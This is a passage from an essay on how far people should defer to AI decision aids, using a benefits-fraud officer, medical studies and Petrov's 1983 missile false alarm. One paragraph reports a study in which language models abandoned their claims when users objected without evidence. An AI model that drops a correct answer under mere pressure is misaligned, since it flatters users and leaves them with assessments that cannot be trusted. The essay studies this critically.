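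There is another difference if "defer" means giving the system's output great weight, and not just adopting its answer. Suppose that fraud and honesty are equally likely among some group of claims, that the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. As with the engineer and the resident, the software is right 79 per cent of the time when they disagree. Suppose the software indicates fraud but the claim seems honest to the officer. If she ignores her own impression, she will be 90 per cent sure of fraud and will stop the payment. If she counts it, she will be 79 per cent sure, just short of the 80 per cent she needs to stop the payment, so she should pay the claimant even though she agrees with the software that the claim is probably fraudulent.

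That is the best case for the total evidence view in an office like hers. But the view requires her to weigh the evidence accurately, which the radiologists couldn't do. One solution is to use a formula to weigh it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that optimally combining the AI's predictions with the opinions radiologists had formed without it would have been more accurate than the AI alone. An officer could record her own view before seeing the flag, and the office could combine the two according to how often each had been right. The office would have to watch for her exaggerating her views to get the result she wanted.

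Lange also suggests that a user with new information could ask the AI for an updated assessment. This is sensible if the AI can distinguish new information from pressure. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged 14 language models with remarks such as "That's completely false", which contained no evidence. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies and abandoned it in 15 per cent. One small model abandoned its claim 40 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 less than 1 per cent. If a model changes its answer under pressure, an officer who complains about a flag and gets a different answer has learned nothing about the claimant. She should give the model the facts about the mixed-up files and see whether they change its answer.

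### Practice and opacity

Lange thinks his rule would protect people's skills, because users have to stay alert for exceptions. But an officer who defers in 98 cases out of 100 gets little practice at judging claims, and she needs that practice for the other two. AI may also help most the people who have the most left to learn. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. If trainees always work with the suggestions, they may never become specialists who could catch the model's mistakes.

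An office could have officers judge some claims before they see the flag, as the doctors did in the seven medical studies. Doing this for one claim in twenty would keep the officers in practice and let the office measure how often each officer is right when she and the software disagree, while doing it for every claim would use up much of the time the software saves.

Opacity makes Lange's fourth exception hard to apply. The officer can't tell whether the address mismatch is new evidence unless she knows whether the software used the address. A list of the records it consulted might be enough, since she doesn't need to understand the whole calculation. Fuller explanations have mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that in one reasoning task, adding an explanation to an AI's prediction made people more confident but not more accurate. On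 questions from the American law school admission test, however, people recovered from the AI's errors best when they had explanations. The quotations that the Los Angeles assistant provides have an advantage because a reader can check them against the file.

### The same mistake many times

An officer who wrongly distrusts people with several addresses harms the claimants on her own list. If the software makes the same mistake, it affects everyone in the country who has moved often. Thousands of people may lose their rent money in the same week, and they will all appeal to the same few panels. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) covers a state system that made automated fraud determinations from 2013 to 2015. The courts and the legislature worked from 2017 to 2024 to reverse them.

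Errors of this kind also change what an officer can learn from other cases. Suppose that the last ten flagged claimants who had moved because their landlords sold the property all turned out to be honest. The eleventh is then much less likely to be a fraud than the general figure of 15.4 per cent suggests. But each officer may have seen only one of the ten and put it down to bad luck, so the office has to collect the results for anyone to notice the pattern. It can then correct the software for everybody, which is much easier than correcting the different prejudices of fifty officers.

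Buying a second system may not help, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with several AI helpers. AI advice led the teams to abandon a correct answer 1.7 per cent of the time overall, but more than 10 per cent of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

### Petrov's alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet Union's early-warning centre south-west of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from an American base. Four more reports followed. The computers checked the data again and displayed "HIGH RELIABILITY". According to Weggemans, the protocol required Petrov to report an attack, and Soviet retaliation would probably have followed. If the missiles were real, they would land within about 20 minutes. He told his superior that the system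 had malfunctioned, which he later called a 50-50 guess. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds over North Dakota for missiles.

If Petrov really thought the chances were even, he wasn't claiming to know better than the system, although people often tell this story to show that human judgment is better than a computer's. His decision was still right because the two possible mistakes were so unequal. A false report of an attack might have started a nuclear war. Failing to report a real one would have deprived Soviet leaders of valuable warning time, but a report couldn't have stopped missiles already in the air. If a false report was even nine times as bad as a missed attack, he needed to be more than 90 per cent sure an attack was real before reporting it.

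Petrov probably had reason to think an attack less likely than not. Suppose there was one chance in 10,000 of an American attack that night, and the system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000 but never missed a real attack. An alarm would then be genuine about 9 per cent of the time. The four further reports shouldn't have raised that figure by much, since one satellite looking at the same clouds could produce all five. The words "HIGH RELIABILITY" shouldn't have raised it by much either, if the computers had only gone over the same data again. Five missiles would also have been an odd way to begin a nuclear war. The system wasn't designed to allow for that, so under Lange's rule it would count as a reason of Petrov's own.

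Petrov's success is still poor evidence that operators in general should trust their instincts. He is famous because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack might have had reasons that seemed just as good at the time. A benefits office can investigate a few hundred overrides and find out whether its staff are right more often than the software. Nobody could have done that for nuclear attacks, because there had never been one for the system to detect. Without such a record, Petrov had to rely mostly on how bad each mistake would be.
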